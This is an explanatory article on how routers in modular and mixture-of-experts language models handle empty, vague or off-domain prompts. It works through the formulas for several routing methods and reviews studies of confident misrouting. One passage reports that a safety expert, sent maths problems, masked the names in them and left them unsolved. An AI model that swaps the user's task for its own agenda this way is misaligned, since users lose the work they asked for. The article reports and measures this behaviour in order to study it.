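$$w_j(\text{empty})=P(D=j)$$

A beginning-of-text token doesn't change this, because the experts receive that token but never predict it. The stored prior alone therefore determines which expert answers a blank message, and developers have to estimate that prior in advance.

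As Gururangan and colleagues describe the procedure, this takes extra text that the experts haven't trained on. Developers run the experts on one passage after another, calculate the weights for each, and keep an exponential moving average. A common form of such an average is

$$\pi_j^{\text{new}}=(1-\lambda)\,\pi_j^{\text{old}}+\lambda\,P(D=j\mid \text{latest passage})$$

where π<sub>j</sub> is the running estimate of the prior and λ sets how much the latest passage counts. Take eight experts with equal starting priors and, for illustration, a λ of 0.3. Ten chemistry passages that the experts identify with near certainty raise the prior for chemistry from 12.5% to 97.5%. A single legal passage then lowers it to 68% and gives the legal expert 30%. The estimate depends heavily on the last few passages, so the order of the sample can affect who answers a blank message.

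This works well on a benchmark that takes its texts from one source at a time. Gururangan and colleagues point out that it assumes neighbouring test documents come from the same distribution, which is a poor assumption for an assistant whose users ask about law one minute and chemistry the next. A prior estimated from a representative sample of those users' questions would at least spread the weight over several experts.

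Branch-Train-Merge kept this prior fixed during evaluation. The weights still depend on each prompt through the likelihoods, so the landlord question can shift them towards the legal expert. A blank message has no likelihoods to shift them, so it always gets the same mixture of experts.

### Prediction scores without a prior

Shi and colleagues compared FlexOlmo with a version of Branch-Train-Merge that has no stored prior. It calculates each expert's loss on the prompt, *L<sub>i</sub>*(*x*), and converts the losses to weights:

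$$w_i(x)=\frac{\exp(-L_i(x)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-L_j(x)/\tau)}$$

The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour the expert with the lowest loss. If the loss is a total over tokens, every expert has a loss of zero on an empty prompt and the weights are equal. If the loss is an average per token, it is zero divided by zero, which is also why perplexity is undefined. Software might then stop with an error or carry an invalid number into the next step.

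Equal weights don't necessarily lead to a random choice of subject. Shi and colleagues averaged the experts' *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts to probabilities, whereas the formula at the start of this section averages the probabilities. Averaging logits favours words to which all the experts assign a high probability.

For example, suppose one of eight experts gives "Synthesis" a probability of 20% as the first word and the other seven give it 0.01%, while all eight give "The" 5%. "The" is then twice as likely as "Synthesis" if the probabilities are averaged, and about 190 times as likely if the logits are averaged. Averaging logits equally should therefore tend to produce a first word that is common to many domains, which delays the choice of subject but does not prevent it.

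In the comparison with eight experts, Shi and colleagues kept only the two with the largest weights. An empty prompt gives all eight the same weight, so the software's tie-breaking rule would determine which two are kept, perhaps by their position in a list.

Running every expert on the prompt is also expensive. Filippova and colleagues (2024), in *No Need to Talk*, instead used much smaller language models, one for each expert, to score the beginning of a text. The expert whose small model gives those *m* tokens the highest probability handles the rest:

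$$j^{*}=\arg\max_j\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log q_j(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

Here *q<sub>j</sub>* is the prediction of the small model for expert *j*. An empty prompt has no tokens, so every sum is zero and all experts tie. Many programming libraries break ties by returning the first entry, in which case the first expert in the list would receive every empty prompt.

A prompt containing only a full stop breaks the tie, but on very weak evidence. If two in a million chemistry papers and one in a million legal documents begin with a full stop, the evidence favours chemistry by only 2 to 1. A router that always picks the highest-scoring expert will still send every such prompt to the chemistry expert.

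### Distance to the nearest cluster

Gururangan and colleagues route by the words in the text, without running any of the experts. Their router works in five steps:

1. It deletes common words such as "the" and "of" (*stop words*), using a fixed list, and replaces numbers with a dummy token.
2. It counts the remaining words and gives more weight to those that appear in few documents, a scheme called *tf-idf*.
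3. It compresses the counts to 100 numbers that capture which words tend to occur together.
4. It normalises those numbers.
5. It measures the distance from the result, *h<sub>x</sub>*, to the centre *c<sub>j</sub>* of each cluster.

The distances then determine the weights:

$$w_j(x)\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_x-c_j\rVert^2}{T}\right)$$

The router can keep all the experts or only the nearest few, and it rescales their weights to add up to 1. A low temperature *T* puts most of the weight on the nearest cluster. With all 32 experts active, perplexity was 13.01 at *T* = 0.1 and 15.04 at *T* = 1. A single model trained on all the data had a perplexity of 13.82, so spreading the weight too evenly made the experts perform worse than the single model.

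An empty prompt has no words to count, so steps 2 and 3 produce 100 zeros. Several other kinds of input also produce 100 zeros. "What is it?" probably consists entirely of stop words, and standard tf-idf software ignores punctuation and any word absent from the text used to build its vocabulary. A question in a script missing from that text would therefore give this router the same input as an empty prompt.

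#### The effect of normalisation

The result for these inputs depends on step 4, which Gururangan and colleagues describe as removing the vector's mean and scaling it to unit variance. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the instructions for the researchers' released code, *Cluster-Branch-Train-Merge (c-BTM)*, doesn't specify the calculation, so it could be done in at least two ways.

The software adjusts each of the 100 numbers representing a document by subtracting that number's mean across the training documents, μ, and dividing by its standard deviation, σ. An empty prompt starts as all zeros, so it always lands on the point with coordinates −μ/σ. An average document would land on zero, so this router wouldn't treat an empty prompt as an average document. Any of the clusters could be the nearest to the empty prompt.

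Alternatively, the software adjusts each document's 100 numbers by their own mean and spread. For an empty prompt the spread is zero, so dividing by it gives an undefined value. Many programs avoid this by leaving a vector of zeros unchanged. If this one does, the empty prompt stays at zero and goes to the cluster whose centre is closest to zero.

That has a surprising consequence. After this kind of normalisation, every ordinary document's vector has the same length, *R*. The centre of a cluster is the average of its documents' vectors, which gives

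$$\lVert c_j\rVert^2=R^2-V_j$$

where *V<sub>j</sub>* is the average squared distance between the cluster's documents and its centre. The centre closest to zero belongs to the cluster with the largest *V<sub>j</sub>*, meaning the one with the most varied documents. An empty prompt would therefore go to the expert with the least focused training data. That might be a fairly good choice, since such an expert could have broader abilities, but nothing in the method aims for it.

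The temperature results suggest that the vectors were scaled further, perhaps to a length of 1. If each of the 100 numbers had a variance of 1, squared distances to different clusters would typically differ by several units. Temperatures of 0.1 and 1 would then both give nearly all the weight to one expert, and perplexity would hardly change between them. It changed by two points, which suggests that the squared distances differ by a few tenths. The result about varied clusters holds for any length, as long as all the vectors share it.

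On this scale, an empty prompt could go to more than one expert. If three centres had squared lengths of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45, a temperature of 0.1 would give their experts weights of 72%, 26% and 2%. The weights would be the same for every empty prompt, whatever the user had meant to send.

According to Ecosyste.ms, the researchers released the fitted word-counting and clustering files for both corpora, with between 2 and 128 clusters. Anyone can pass an empty string through these files to see which cluster it reaches, or whether the calculation fails, without running a language model.

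#### A single word can decide

A topic-neutral prompt may contain one or two words that are not on the stop-word list, and those words then determine the whole vector. In the web corpus with 32 clusters, "know" is one of the five most characteristic words of a cluster with "just", "like" and "don", so "You know," would probably go to that cluster's expert. In the academic corpus, "study" leads a cluster with "risk", "age", "data" and "group", so "This study analyzes" would probably go to an expert on medical or population studies. In Kwon and Zou's samples, general models also tended to write about medicine after research-style openings, but because of the models' predictions rather than a word count.

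If software passed a chat template to this router as ordinary text, a blank message would contain the words "user" and "assistant". "User" is the top word of an academic cluster that also includes "data", "information" and "service", so the router might send the blank message to an expert on computing. The experts in this study were base models with no chat template, so this problem would arise only if someone adapted the method for chat.

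For the short, informal tweets in the hate-speech test, this router gave the most weight to an expert whose cluster had the top words "data", "software" and "download". The next expert's cluster had "click", "website" and "page". These words have more to do with web pages than with abuse. Each input also included eight worked examples, so the router received more text than a single tweet.

Gururangan and colleagues also tested a router that weights each expert by its accuracy on the worked examples and ignores the words. With only the top expert active, average accuracy over the six classification tasks rose from 65.4% to 68.1%. This router sets its weights once for a whole task, so a blank input would get the same expert as any other input in that task. Another version starts with all experts weighted equally and updates the weights after each test example, so a blank first input would get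 an equal mixture.

### Classifiers and written instructions

A router can also be a classifier that assigns the prompt to a domain. Shi and colleagues gave a general chat model a numbered list of domains, including "Other", and asked it for the number that fit the text. The system then runs only the corresponding expert on the prompt.

The choice of chat model as router made a large difference. In a test with four experts, the system scored 41.5 on mathematics benchmarks when an OLMo 2 model chose the expert and 21.5 when a Llama 3.1 model did. The mathematics expert alone scored 50.4. The experts and instructions were the same in both cases, so the Llama model must have sent many more mathematics questions to the wrong expert, even though their subject was clear.

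"Other" is the sensible label for a blank message, and it presumably leads to the public model. But the instructions end by requesting a number and don't mention blank text. The classifier is a language model, so it might choose "Other", classify the list of domains instead, or reply by requesting the missing text. That last reply would contain no number, so the software would need its own rule for it.

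A conventional trained classifier gives a more predictable kind of answer. It converts the prompt to a vector *h* and calculates

$$P(\text{domain}\mid x)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

where *W* and *b* are numbers learned in training and *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If *h* comes from word counts, an empty prompt makes it zero and leaves softmax(*b*), a fixed set of probabilities that the classifier learned as a baseline. If *h* comes from a language model, an empty prompt still produces a vector, because the model processes a start token or template markers. That vector, *h*<sub>0</sub>, is also fixed, so the classifier always returns softmax(*Wh*<sub>0</sub> + *b*).

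The training data may contain no example like *h*<sub>0</sub>. In that case, the classifier's label for an empty prompt is a side effect of fitting other prompts, and retraining could change that label without changing the classifier's accuracy on ordinary questions.

### FlexOlmo's linear gates

FlexOlmo's router works inside the model. Each of its 32 layers contains eight experts, one public and seven trained on particular domains, along with a *gate* that scores them for each token. An expert's score is the product of its learned vector, *r<sub>i</sub>*, with the token's *hidden state*, *x*, the list of 4,096 numbers that represents the token at that layer. A domain expert outscores the public one if

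$$r_i\cdot x+b_i>r_{\text{pub}}\cdot x$$

Shi and colleagues made the bias *b<sub>i</sub>* negative, so a domain expert needs a clear advantage to be chosen. The layer runs the four experts with the highest scores and adds their outputs, weighted by a softmax of the scores.

The public expert therefore usually takes part, but it drops out of a layer if at least four of the seven domain experts outscore it. Shi and colleagues found that it was often active, whatever the domain of the text. In a smaller system with four experts, removing the bias lowered the average benchmark score from 46.7 to 45.8.

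Only one of the four active experts can be the public one, so at least three domain experts process every token, even in a blank message, although the router may give them small weights. All the attention layers come from the public model, and Shi and colleagues kept them frozen while training the experts, so part of the public model processes every prompt, whichever experts the router selects.

#### The route of the start token

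In a model of this type, a token can draw information only from earlier tokens. The start token has none before it, so its hidden state at every layer is the same for all prompts. The gates therefore select the same experts for it whether the user asks about chemistry or a landlord, or sends nothing. The empty prompt is different because the model has to predict the first word from this position alone.

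The training method gives little indication of which experts the router will choose for an empty prompt. Shi and colleagues trained each domain expert alongside the frozen public expert, using only text from that domain. If each training document began with a start token, each expert learned how documents in its domain typically open, and each gate could lower its training error by giving its own expert a high score at that token.

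After merging, several domain experts may therefore have high scores for the start token. These scores were never compared with one another during training, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge for routing in general. The negative bias lowers the scores, but the formula doesn't show which effect is stronger.

An optional step compares the experts directly. Each data owner uses a classifier to find public documents that resemble its private ones, and the developers retrain the gates on these documents together with ordinary public text. The start token then precedes many kinds of document, so the gates must learn scores that work reasonably well across the mixture. In the full system, this step raised the average benchmark score from 51.3 to 52.4. It should also make the response to an empty prompt depend less on separately learned scores, but those benchmarks don't test that.

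### Gates in a modular chat model

The chat system by Morrison and colleagues has five experts in each layer. One, the *anchor*, contains the feedforward networks of the original chat model, and the others specialise in mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The researchers trained the gates last, with everything else frozen, on 5% of the conversations used to train the experts, sampled to include every domain.

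In the main version, all five experts process every token. The anchor therefore always takes part, and the gates decide only how much each expert contributes. The researchers also tested versions that run fewer experts, where the anchor has to compete for a place:

| Experts active for each token | Overall score | Mathematics | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 12.2 | 22.8 |
| 2 | 38.8 | 23.4 | 27.5 |
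| 3 | 36.8 | 19.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.2 | 55.1 | 28.5 |
| 5 | 49.1 | 56.2 | 28.4 |

The original chat model scored 23.6 on mathematics and 28.5 on knowledge. The combined system scored lower on both when its gates could use only one expert at a time, even though it contained a mathematics expert and a general expert consisting of the original model's feedforward networks.

The layers that all the experts share also differ from FlexOlmo's. Morrison and colleagues let the attention layers change during reinforcement learning, then averaged the different versions. Because specialised training has altered these layers, activating the anchor isn't equivalent to falling back on the original chat model.

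A blank message reaches these gates as a sequence of template markers. The markers that open the user's turn come before the user's words, so they take the same route in every conversation that begins the same way. The first difference comes at the marker that closes the turn, which here directly follows the opening markers. Training conversations presumably contain few or no empty turns, so the gates have been trained little or not at all on the hidden states at that marker and at the assistant header after it. The model writes the first word of its reply from those states. The gates will still score these states, but their training gives no particular reason to expect the scores to favour the anchor.

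### Choosing once or at every token

Filippova's router and Shi's instructed classifier choose an expert once, before generation begins. The cluster router recalculates its weights at every token, and the gates in FlexOlmo and Morrison's system make a separate choice at every token and layer.

If the router chooses an expert only once, an arbitrary choice on an empty prompt lasts for the whole reply. A chemistry expert chosen this way may drift towards chemistry, but its output can't affect the routing. If the router chooses repeatedly during the reply, the text the expert has written becomes part of the input to the next choice.

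With the cluster router, an empty prompt might start with a 72% weight on the chemistry expert. Opening stop words, such as "The", don't change the weights. Once the system writes "synthesis", the only word counted is a chemistry term, so the weight on the chemistry expert should rise. That makes further chemistry terms more likely, and these raise the weight again. This feedback follows from the formula, but the perplexity tests by Gururangan and colleagues don't measure it because they used existing documents. In those tests, fixing the weights for the second half of a document did no harm, so the weights had apparently settled by then.

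Feedback doesn't have to favour the expert that starts with the most weight. If the system updates the weights by Bayes' rule at every token and samples from the weighted mixture of the experts' probabilities, each expert's weight, averaged over possible replies, stays the same, as a subject's average probability did within a single expert. A prior of 70% for chemistry and 30% for law would therefore produce about those shares of replies to blank messages, provided the two experts write clearly different text.

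The cluster router lacks this property because its weights don't depend on how likely each expert was to produce a word. Suppose a medical expert and an education expert have equal weights, and each begins with "study" 10% of the time. Bayes' rule would leave the weights equal after that word because both experts were equally likely to write it. A cluster router might move to 90% medicine because "study" lies near the centre of a medical cluster. If other first words left the weights unchanged, the average weight on medicine would rise from 50% to 54% after one word. Over a longer text, such shifts could give one expert a much larger share of replies than its starting weight.

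Repeated routing lets the weights change when the user follows a blank message with a real question. But if the cluster router reads the whole conversation, they may barely move, because the expert's earlier reply remains in the text. If that reply was a page of chemistry, "Can my landlord keep my deposit?" adds only two or three content words to a count that may contain hundreds of chemistry terms.

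A router that uses Bayes' rule can be even slower to recover. If the chemistry expert gives each token of its own reply twice the probability that the legal expert does, 100 tokens multiply the odds for chemistry by 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. A legal question that favours law by 1,000 to 1 can't outweigh those odds. Linear gates score each token's current hidden state and keep no running total, so they can switch as soon as the new question changes that state enough.

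## Why can a router be confident and wrong?

A router's weight measures how much better one expert fits a prompt than the other experts do, not whether that expert fits well. A prompt outside every expert's domain can therefore get the same 98% weight as a prompt from the chosen expert's own domain.

### Weights that ignore distance

Take the router that measures distances to cluster centres, and simplify it to two experts and two numbers per prompt. The chemistry centre is at (1, 0), the law centre is at (−1, 0), and the temperature *T* is 0.1. A prompt at (0.1, 0) lies just on the chemistry side of the midpoint. Its squared distance is 0.81 from the chemistry centre and 1.21 from the law centre, so the chemistry expert's weight is

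$$w_{\text{chem}}=\frac{e^{-0.81/0.1}}{e^{-0.81/0.1}+e^{-1.21/0.1}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4}}\approx 0.982$$

If the prompt moves to (0.1, 50), it is about 50 units from each centre, while the centres are only 2 units apart. Both squared distances grow by 2,500, so the difference between them is still 0.4 and the weight is still 98.2%.

| Position of the prompt | Squared distance to chemistry | Squared distance to law | Weight on chemistry |
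|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.81 | 1.21 | 98.2% |
| (0.1, 0.995) | 1.80 | 2.20 | 98.2% |
| (0.1, 50) | 2,500.81 | 2,501.21 | 98.2% |

For a prompt at any position (*x*, *y*), the two squared distances differ by 4*x*, which gives

$$w_{\text{chem}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4x/T}}$$

The weights do not depend on the coordinate *y*, although the raw scores do. The chemistry score is about 0.0003 for the prompt at (0.1, 0) and about 10<sup>−10,861</sup> for the one at (0.1, 50). Dividing the scores by their total, so that the weights add up to 1, removes that difference.

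A distance of 50 is an exaggeration, because routers often scale their vectors to a fixed length, but scaling doesn't remove the problem. The point (0.1, 0.995) has a length of almost exactly 1. It is nearly at right angles to both centres, so the prompt has little in common with either cluster, but the router still gives the chemistry expert 98.2%.

Much of this confidence comes from the low temperature. At *T* = 1, the same prompts would give chemistry only 60%. Gururangan and colleagues used *T* = 0.1 because it gave the lowest perplexity in almost every configuration they tried, but they measured perplexity on unseen documents from the same corpus they had clustered. A sharp preference is useful on such documents because some expert has trained on similar text. The test doesn't show which temperature suits a prompt unlike anything in the corpus.

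A router whose weights add up to 1 can indicate "none of these" only if one of its options means that. The classifier that Shi and colleagues tested had such an option, the label "Other". A router with eight experts and no such option always gives at least one expert a weight of 12.5% or more.

### Routing works well on familiar text

A router's confident errors matter more because routers can be extremely accurate on text from known domains. Kumaresan compared a trained router with an ideal one that sends every text to the expert for its domain. Over code, science and fiction, their average losses differed by about 0.000003. The trained router gave the correct expert more than 99.9% of the weight.

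The router had been trained on a mixture of the same three domains, and Python code, exam questions and novels are easy to tell apart. The result shows that a simple router can recognise domains it has seen, but not how it would handle an unfamiliar one, such as tenancy agreements.

A harder test is whether the chosen expert is the best one for each prompt. Lovett, Lim and Vosoughi (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing*, trained seven experts on prompts from seven safety benchmarks, covering subjects such as privacy, harmful requests and attempts to bypass a model's rules. Each expert was a small set of parameters added to the same chat model. Each also had a position in a space of prompts, which shifted during training to increase that expert's share of the prompts in competition with the others. These shifts did not depend on the experts' losses.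 To route a new prompt, the system picks the expert with the largest share at that point in the space.

In the configuration with the most spread-out prompts, that expert had the lowest loss of the seven on about 90% of unseen prompts. Giving each prompt the shares of another prompt chosen at random reduced the figure to about 15%, which is close to chance for seven experts. With the prompts packed more closely together, that expert had the lowest loss on 83% to 87% of them, and an appendix reports 71% to 73% for the main seven-expert system on three different splits of the data.

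The "best" expert is the one with the lowest loss on the whole text, including the user's prompt, and nearly half of the training records had no answer. An expert could therefore be best by predicting the wording of prompts from its benchmark. For six of the seven experts, at least 85% of the test prompts came from a single benchmark, so choosing the best expert was often close to recognising which benchmark the prompt came from.

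### The same router on unfamiliar prompts

Lovett and colleagues then tried seven new datasets, one for each kind of prompt in the training data. On the original benchmarks, 69% to 100% of prompts had reached the expert for their category. On six of the new datasets, only 3% to 26% did. On the seventh, the privacy dataset, 90% did, but that data came from the same publisher as the original privacy data.

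On three of the new datasets, the experts that the router chose did better than the expert for the category. But on a new collection of harmful requests, the harm expert predicted the answers best in 72% of cases but received only 26% of the prompts. Adding a second source of harmful requests to the training data improved the expert, but the router didn't send it more of these prompts. The researchers traced the failure to where the model that converts text to numbers had placed the prompts in its embedding space.

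Another test used 1,319 school mathematics problems, a subject that none of the seven benchmarks covered. In each of three training runs, the router sent between 118 and 176 of them (9% to 13%), all containing many names, to the privacy expert. That expert had learned to hide personal details, so it rewrote the problems with the names masked instead of solving them. This is a measured case of an expert replacing the user's task with its own, much like the chemistry expert that responds to "deposit" by writing about copper.

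### Similar text and good answers

All of these routers rely on the assumption that the expert whose training text most resembles the prompt will give the best answer. That expert may not, because a task requires more than vocabulary. For example, detecting hate speech in tweets requires the model to follow the labelled examples in the prompt, and an expert can lose that ability even as it trains on informal text.

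Gururangan and colleagues' accuracy-based router tests this assumption. Its best version put eight labelled examples in the prompt and scored each of the 16 experts on eight more. The table compares average accuracy over the six classification tasks.

| Experts active | Weighted by similarity of words | Weighted by accuracy on eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.4% | 70.7% |
| 4 | 68.8% | 71.9% |
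| 16 | 69.9% | 70.6% |

The experts are the same in both columns, so the whole improvement comes from the choice among them. The improvement is largest when only one expert answers, because there are no other experts' outputs to dilute the effect of a bad choice.

For hate speech, accuracy with one expert rose from 56.4% to 64.8%, close to the seed model's 65.1%, so bad routing may have caused some of what looked like forgetting. The published results list the same task scores for another router, but that router's average doesn't match them, so the scores for individual tasks are less certain than the averages.

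The researchers suggest that accuracy with a few examples depends on factors such as the order of the examples and the mix of labels, which have little to do with subject. A router that counts words can't detect order. But their alternative needs labelled examples of the task, which nobody has for a one-off question and which can't exist for a blank message, because it contains no task.

### When a router sends one language to another's expert

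A router can also fail on a domain it was trained to recognise. Kumaresan made four experts from the same small seed model, for Tamil, Yoruba, Welsh and Python code, and ran the experiment three times with different random seeds. In two runs, the router gave each language's own expert more than 99.98% of the weight. In the other, it gave the Tamil expert 99.84% of the weight for Yoruba text.

| Text | Expert chosen | Weight | Correct? |
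|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba, two runs | Yoruba | Over 99.98% | Yes |
| Yoruba, one run | Tamil | 99.84% | No |
| Patents, three runs | Patents | 91.65% to 98.75% | Yes |

The patent figures come from a separate experiment with medical, legal and patent experts. The router was less confident about patents, where it was right, than about Yoruba in the run where it was wrong. A minimum weight high enough to reject the Yoruba mistake would also have rejected the correct choice for patents in every run.

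The mistake raised the perplexity of Yoruba text from 7.7 to 41.5. The seed model, which had no specialised training, scored 41.9, so the Tamil expert did about as well as the seed model and the system lost nearly all the benefit of having a Yoruba expert. The system's overall improvement over the best single expert fell from 21.8% to 6.1%. Kumaresan leaves this run out of the headline result.

Kumaresan attributes the collapse to the tokenizer, which has no good tokens for Yoruba or Tamil and breaks both into bytes, so their hidden states looked too similar for the router to separate. This explanation is probably incomplete, because Yoruba uses Latin letters with added marks while Tamil has its own script, and the router separated them almost perfectly in the other two runs. Three runs are too few to estimate how often such a collapse happens, but they show that an unlucky run can produce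 a router that is wrong about a whole language with no sign of the error in its weights.

A router's confusion is sometimes visible in its weights. When Kumaresan started the code, science and fiction experts from different stages of the seed model's training, the router's weight for the code expert on fiction rose from nearly zero to 11%.

### Damaged prompts that keep their keywords

If a router's confidence reflected how usable a prompt was, damaging the prompt should lower that confidence. Ghosh, Nath and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics, programming and general-knowledge questions in *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration*. They deleted or masked the numbers, shuffled the sentences, or removed phrases that signal reasoning. They measured the entropy of the router's choices, which is low when the router assigns most of the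 probability to one expert.

Early in training, damaging the prompt often made the router more confident. Later, its responses became more sensible. Damage often made it less certain, changes to the numbers affected routing most on mathematics problems, and shuffled sentences had more effect on the other two tests. But the router sometimes stayed confident after the prompt had lost information needed for the answer.

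Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a legal question with its sentences in scrambled order. The question still contained the words "plaintiff" and "liability", the router confidently picked an expert, and that expert wrote a confident legal conclusion that didn't follow from the facts. They say, without giving counts, that such cases became rarer with training but persisted in tests that cover many subjects.

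The router in the example arguably chose the right subject, since a scrambled legal question is still a legal question and "plaintiff" is good evidence of that. Its confidence was about the subject and didn't measure whether the question could be answered. The same problem arises when content is missing. A router should still send "Summarise this contract" to a legal expert with high confidence, even if the contract isn't included.

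The experiment also differs from domain routing in two ways. Its ten experts were copies of three general chat models, sampled with different amounts of randomness, so none was a law specialist. The router also read the first 30 tokens of each expert's response, so a fluent start could have added to the router's confidence.

### Choosing the wrong expert and having no suitable one

*Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026) divides these failures into two kinds. In a *routing-induced* failure, the system has a suitable expert but the router picks another. Mars's example is "How does the net handle sudden increases in load?", which could go to a computing expert because of its vocabulary even if the user means a fishing net. In a *coverage-induced* failure, the system has no suitable expert. If it has no expert on economics, for example, a question about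 how an online marketplace gains value as it attracts users might go to an expert on computer networks or graph theory.

Mars's paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, but its distinction is useful because better routing can fix only the first kind of failure. Applying the distinction to a measured case requires knowing how well the other experts would have done.

| Case | How the other experts would have done | Kind of failure |
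|---|---|---|
| Yoruba text sent to the Tamil expert | The Yoruba expert had a perplexity of 7.7 instead of 41.5 | Wrong choice |
| New harmful requests sent elsewhere | The harm expert was best for 72% of them | Mostly wrong choice |
| Mathematics problems sent to safety experts | None had trained on mathematics, but some could still predict the solutions | Unclear |

The mathematics case shows why coverage is hard to judge from a list of training domains. The system had no expert trained on mathematics, but Lovett and colleagues found that picking the best expert for each problem after seeing the solution gave a loss of 0.669, almost the same as the original chat model's 0.668. The system had therefore kept much of its mathematical ability, which the router's choices, with a loss of 0.723, did not recover. Part of that gap is unavoidable because no real router could match choices made after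 seeing the solution.

Mars suggests signs that would reveal each kind of failure without such a test. A wrong choice should show one expert with high confidence and an answer from the wrong domain. Missing coverage should show low similarity to every expert, and the experts should either disagree strongly or agree on an unsuitable answer. Because missing coverage can occur with either disagreement or agreement, low similarity is the useful sign. The two-centre example shows that this sign is present in the raw scores but lost in the weights.

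Mars also makes a stronger prediction, borrowed from research on human experts, that specialists should do worse than novices on a problem that merely resembles their own field. The seed model is the equivalent of a novice here. The Tamil expert did no worse than its seed on Yoruba, but the safety experts did worse on mathematics, where the chosen expert solved 42.8% of the problems and the original chat model solved 70.6%. A single set of added parameters trained on all seven benchmarks solved only 19.4%, so the training data itself seems to have been the cause, and dividing it among experts reduced the harm. Neither case properly tests the prediction, which concerns closely related fields.

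An empty prompt fits the second kind of failure better than the first. The suitable response is usually to ask what the user wants, so the system can respond well only if some expert has learned to do that. If the experts were trained only on chemistry, law and code, none will be suitable, and improving the router can't help.

### Do token-level experts have subjects at all?

Mars treats token-level mixture-of-experts models as the clearest case of these failures, but sending a legal question to the "wrong" small network is a meaningful mistake only if those networks specialise by subject.

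*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) included an early analysis that found little sign of experts specialising by subject. The model has eight experts in each layer, two of which process each token. Jiang and colleagues counted how many tokens each expert in the first, middle and last layers received from different kinds of text. The distributions were very similar for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy, and slightly different for a synthetic mathematics dataset.

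The clearer patterns were in syntax. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, and the Python word "self" often did. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share experts. In the middle layer, a token and the next one had the same first-choice expert 24% to 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer an explanation that also accounts for models where subject does matter. The routers are linear gates, like FlexOlmo's, so the experts' scores are *Ph* for a hidden state *h* and a fixed matrix *P*. Two tokens with similar hidden states must therefore get similar scores:

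$$\lVert Ph_1-Ph_2\rVert\le\lVert P\rVert\,\lVert h_1-h_2\rVert$$

The reverse doesn't hold, because if a change *u* in the hidden state satisfies *Pu* = 0, then *h* and *h* + *u* get exactly the same scores, however large *u* is. With eight experts, the weights depend only on seven differences between their scores. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, as in FlexOlmo, at least 4,089 independent directions of change leave the weights as they were. These directions are like the coordinate *y* in the two-centre example. A change that doesn't affect one layer's router may still affect the router in another layer, so the whole model is sensitive to more changes than any single router.

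Wang and colleagues compared how five models routed 100 web texts and 100 mathematics texts. Similar texts used similar experts, and a web text and a mathematics text were less similar than two texts of the same kind, so broad subject does affect routing in these models. They suspect that Mixtral shows so little specialisation because its developers built it from an existing model instead of training the experts from scratch.

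The link between routing and subject matter did not hold at a finer level. The researchers recorded which experts three mixture-of-experts models used to process 30 competition mathematics questions and solutions written by 60 language models. Two solutions to the same question by different writers shared about 60% of their most-used experts, about the same as two solutions by one writer to different questions. A writer's style therefore seems to influence the routing at least as much as the problem does.

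Their results also bear on whether low confidence can serve as a warning. When they shuffled or reversed the tokens of 16 web texts, the routers became less confident. Ghosh's router sometimes stayed confident after a shuffle that moved whole sentences and left each one readable. The two findings are compatible if confidence falls when a text stops looking like language but can stay high when only its meaning is lost. The routers and tests differ too much to tell whether this is the explanation.

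A full stop or a blank message doesn't look scrambled, so it may not trigger that warning. For a base model, an empty prompt is just the first token of a sequence. Wang and colleagues found that the first token's hidden state was far from those of other tokens. That state is still familiar from training, where every sequence has a first token, so there is no particular reason to expect the router to be unsure about it.

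In a chat model, the template may affect which experts are chosen more than the user's message does. The later layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts to read a difficult exam question as to read an article about the history of Wimbledon. Removing the chat template reduced the overlap. The researchers suspect that these layers were already preparing the fixed opening of the model's reply, which is the same whatever the user asks. If so, the model would use much the same late-layer experts for a blank message as for a real question.

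The overlap didn't last once the model began to write. The researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, chosen by their use on a single handwritten paragraph. Loss rose by less than 10% on prompts from four subjects, but it rose substantially when the text included replies. The experts that had seemed unnecessary for reading the prompt were important for answering it, so a router's choices on the prompt alone are a poor guide to which experts will matter for the reply.

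## How should these failures be measured?

A failure rate for a whole modular system doesn't show whether the router picked the wrong expert or whether no expert could have replied well. To find out, a tester has to send the same inputs to the system's parts separately. No published benchmark seems to do this with empty prompts, so the test below combines methods from several studies with simple arithmetic.

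### Testing the parts and the whole

| What receives the input | What the tester records | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model | Many replies | Baseline without specialised training |
| Each expert, bypassing the router | Many replies | Effect of specialised training |
| Router, without generating a reply | The weight on each expert | The router's choice |
| Whole system | Many replies, with the router's weights | What users would get |

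The baseline matters because general models also write about chemistry sometimes. If a chemistry expert and its seed model both do so in 5% of their replies to blank messages, there is no sign that specialised training caused the drift. When the experts are chat models and the seed is a base model, a fairer baseline is a copy of the seed trained only on general conversations.

The inputs should cover zero-length messages, spaces and punctuation, topic-neutral openings, tasks without their material, and off-domain questions. Kwon and Zou's prompts can supply the topic-neutral openings. Tasks without their material can follow the method of *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which took mathematics and science questions that began with background information and deleted the background. Off-domain questions should come from the other experts' domains and from subjects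 that no expert covers. The test also needs ordinary questions from each expert's own domain, because otherwise a system could pass by refusing everything.

Testers should send each input with and without the chat template and save the exact tokens that reach the model. Otherwise they might mistake the effect of a hidden system prompt or a missing marker for the expert's own behaviour. They should also use the same temperature, top-p and length limit for every model.

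Each sample also needs a fresh conversation, because one mistake can affect later replies. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) gave models system prompts that limited them to one job. As a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 70B refused 99.6% of plainly unrelated questions. After it had answered an unrelated question disguised as a relevant one, it refused only 53.0% of the plainly unrelated ones. A separate test with a blank message followed by a real question would show whether topic drift persists similarly.

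Experts are hard to test separately in systems such as FlexOlmo, where gates choose experts at every token. The tester has to record the gate weights throughout the reply and can isolate an expert only by forcing the gates to select it.

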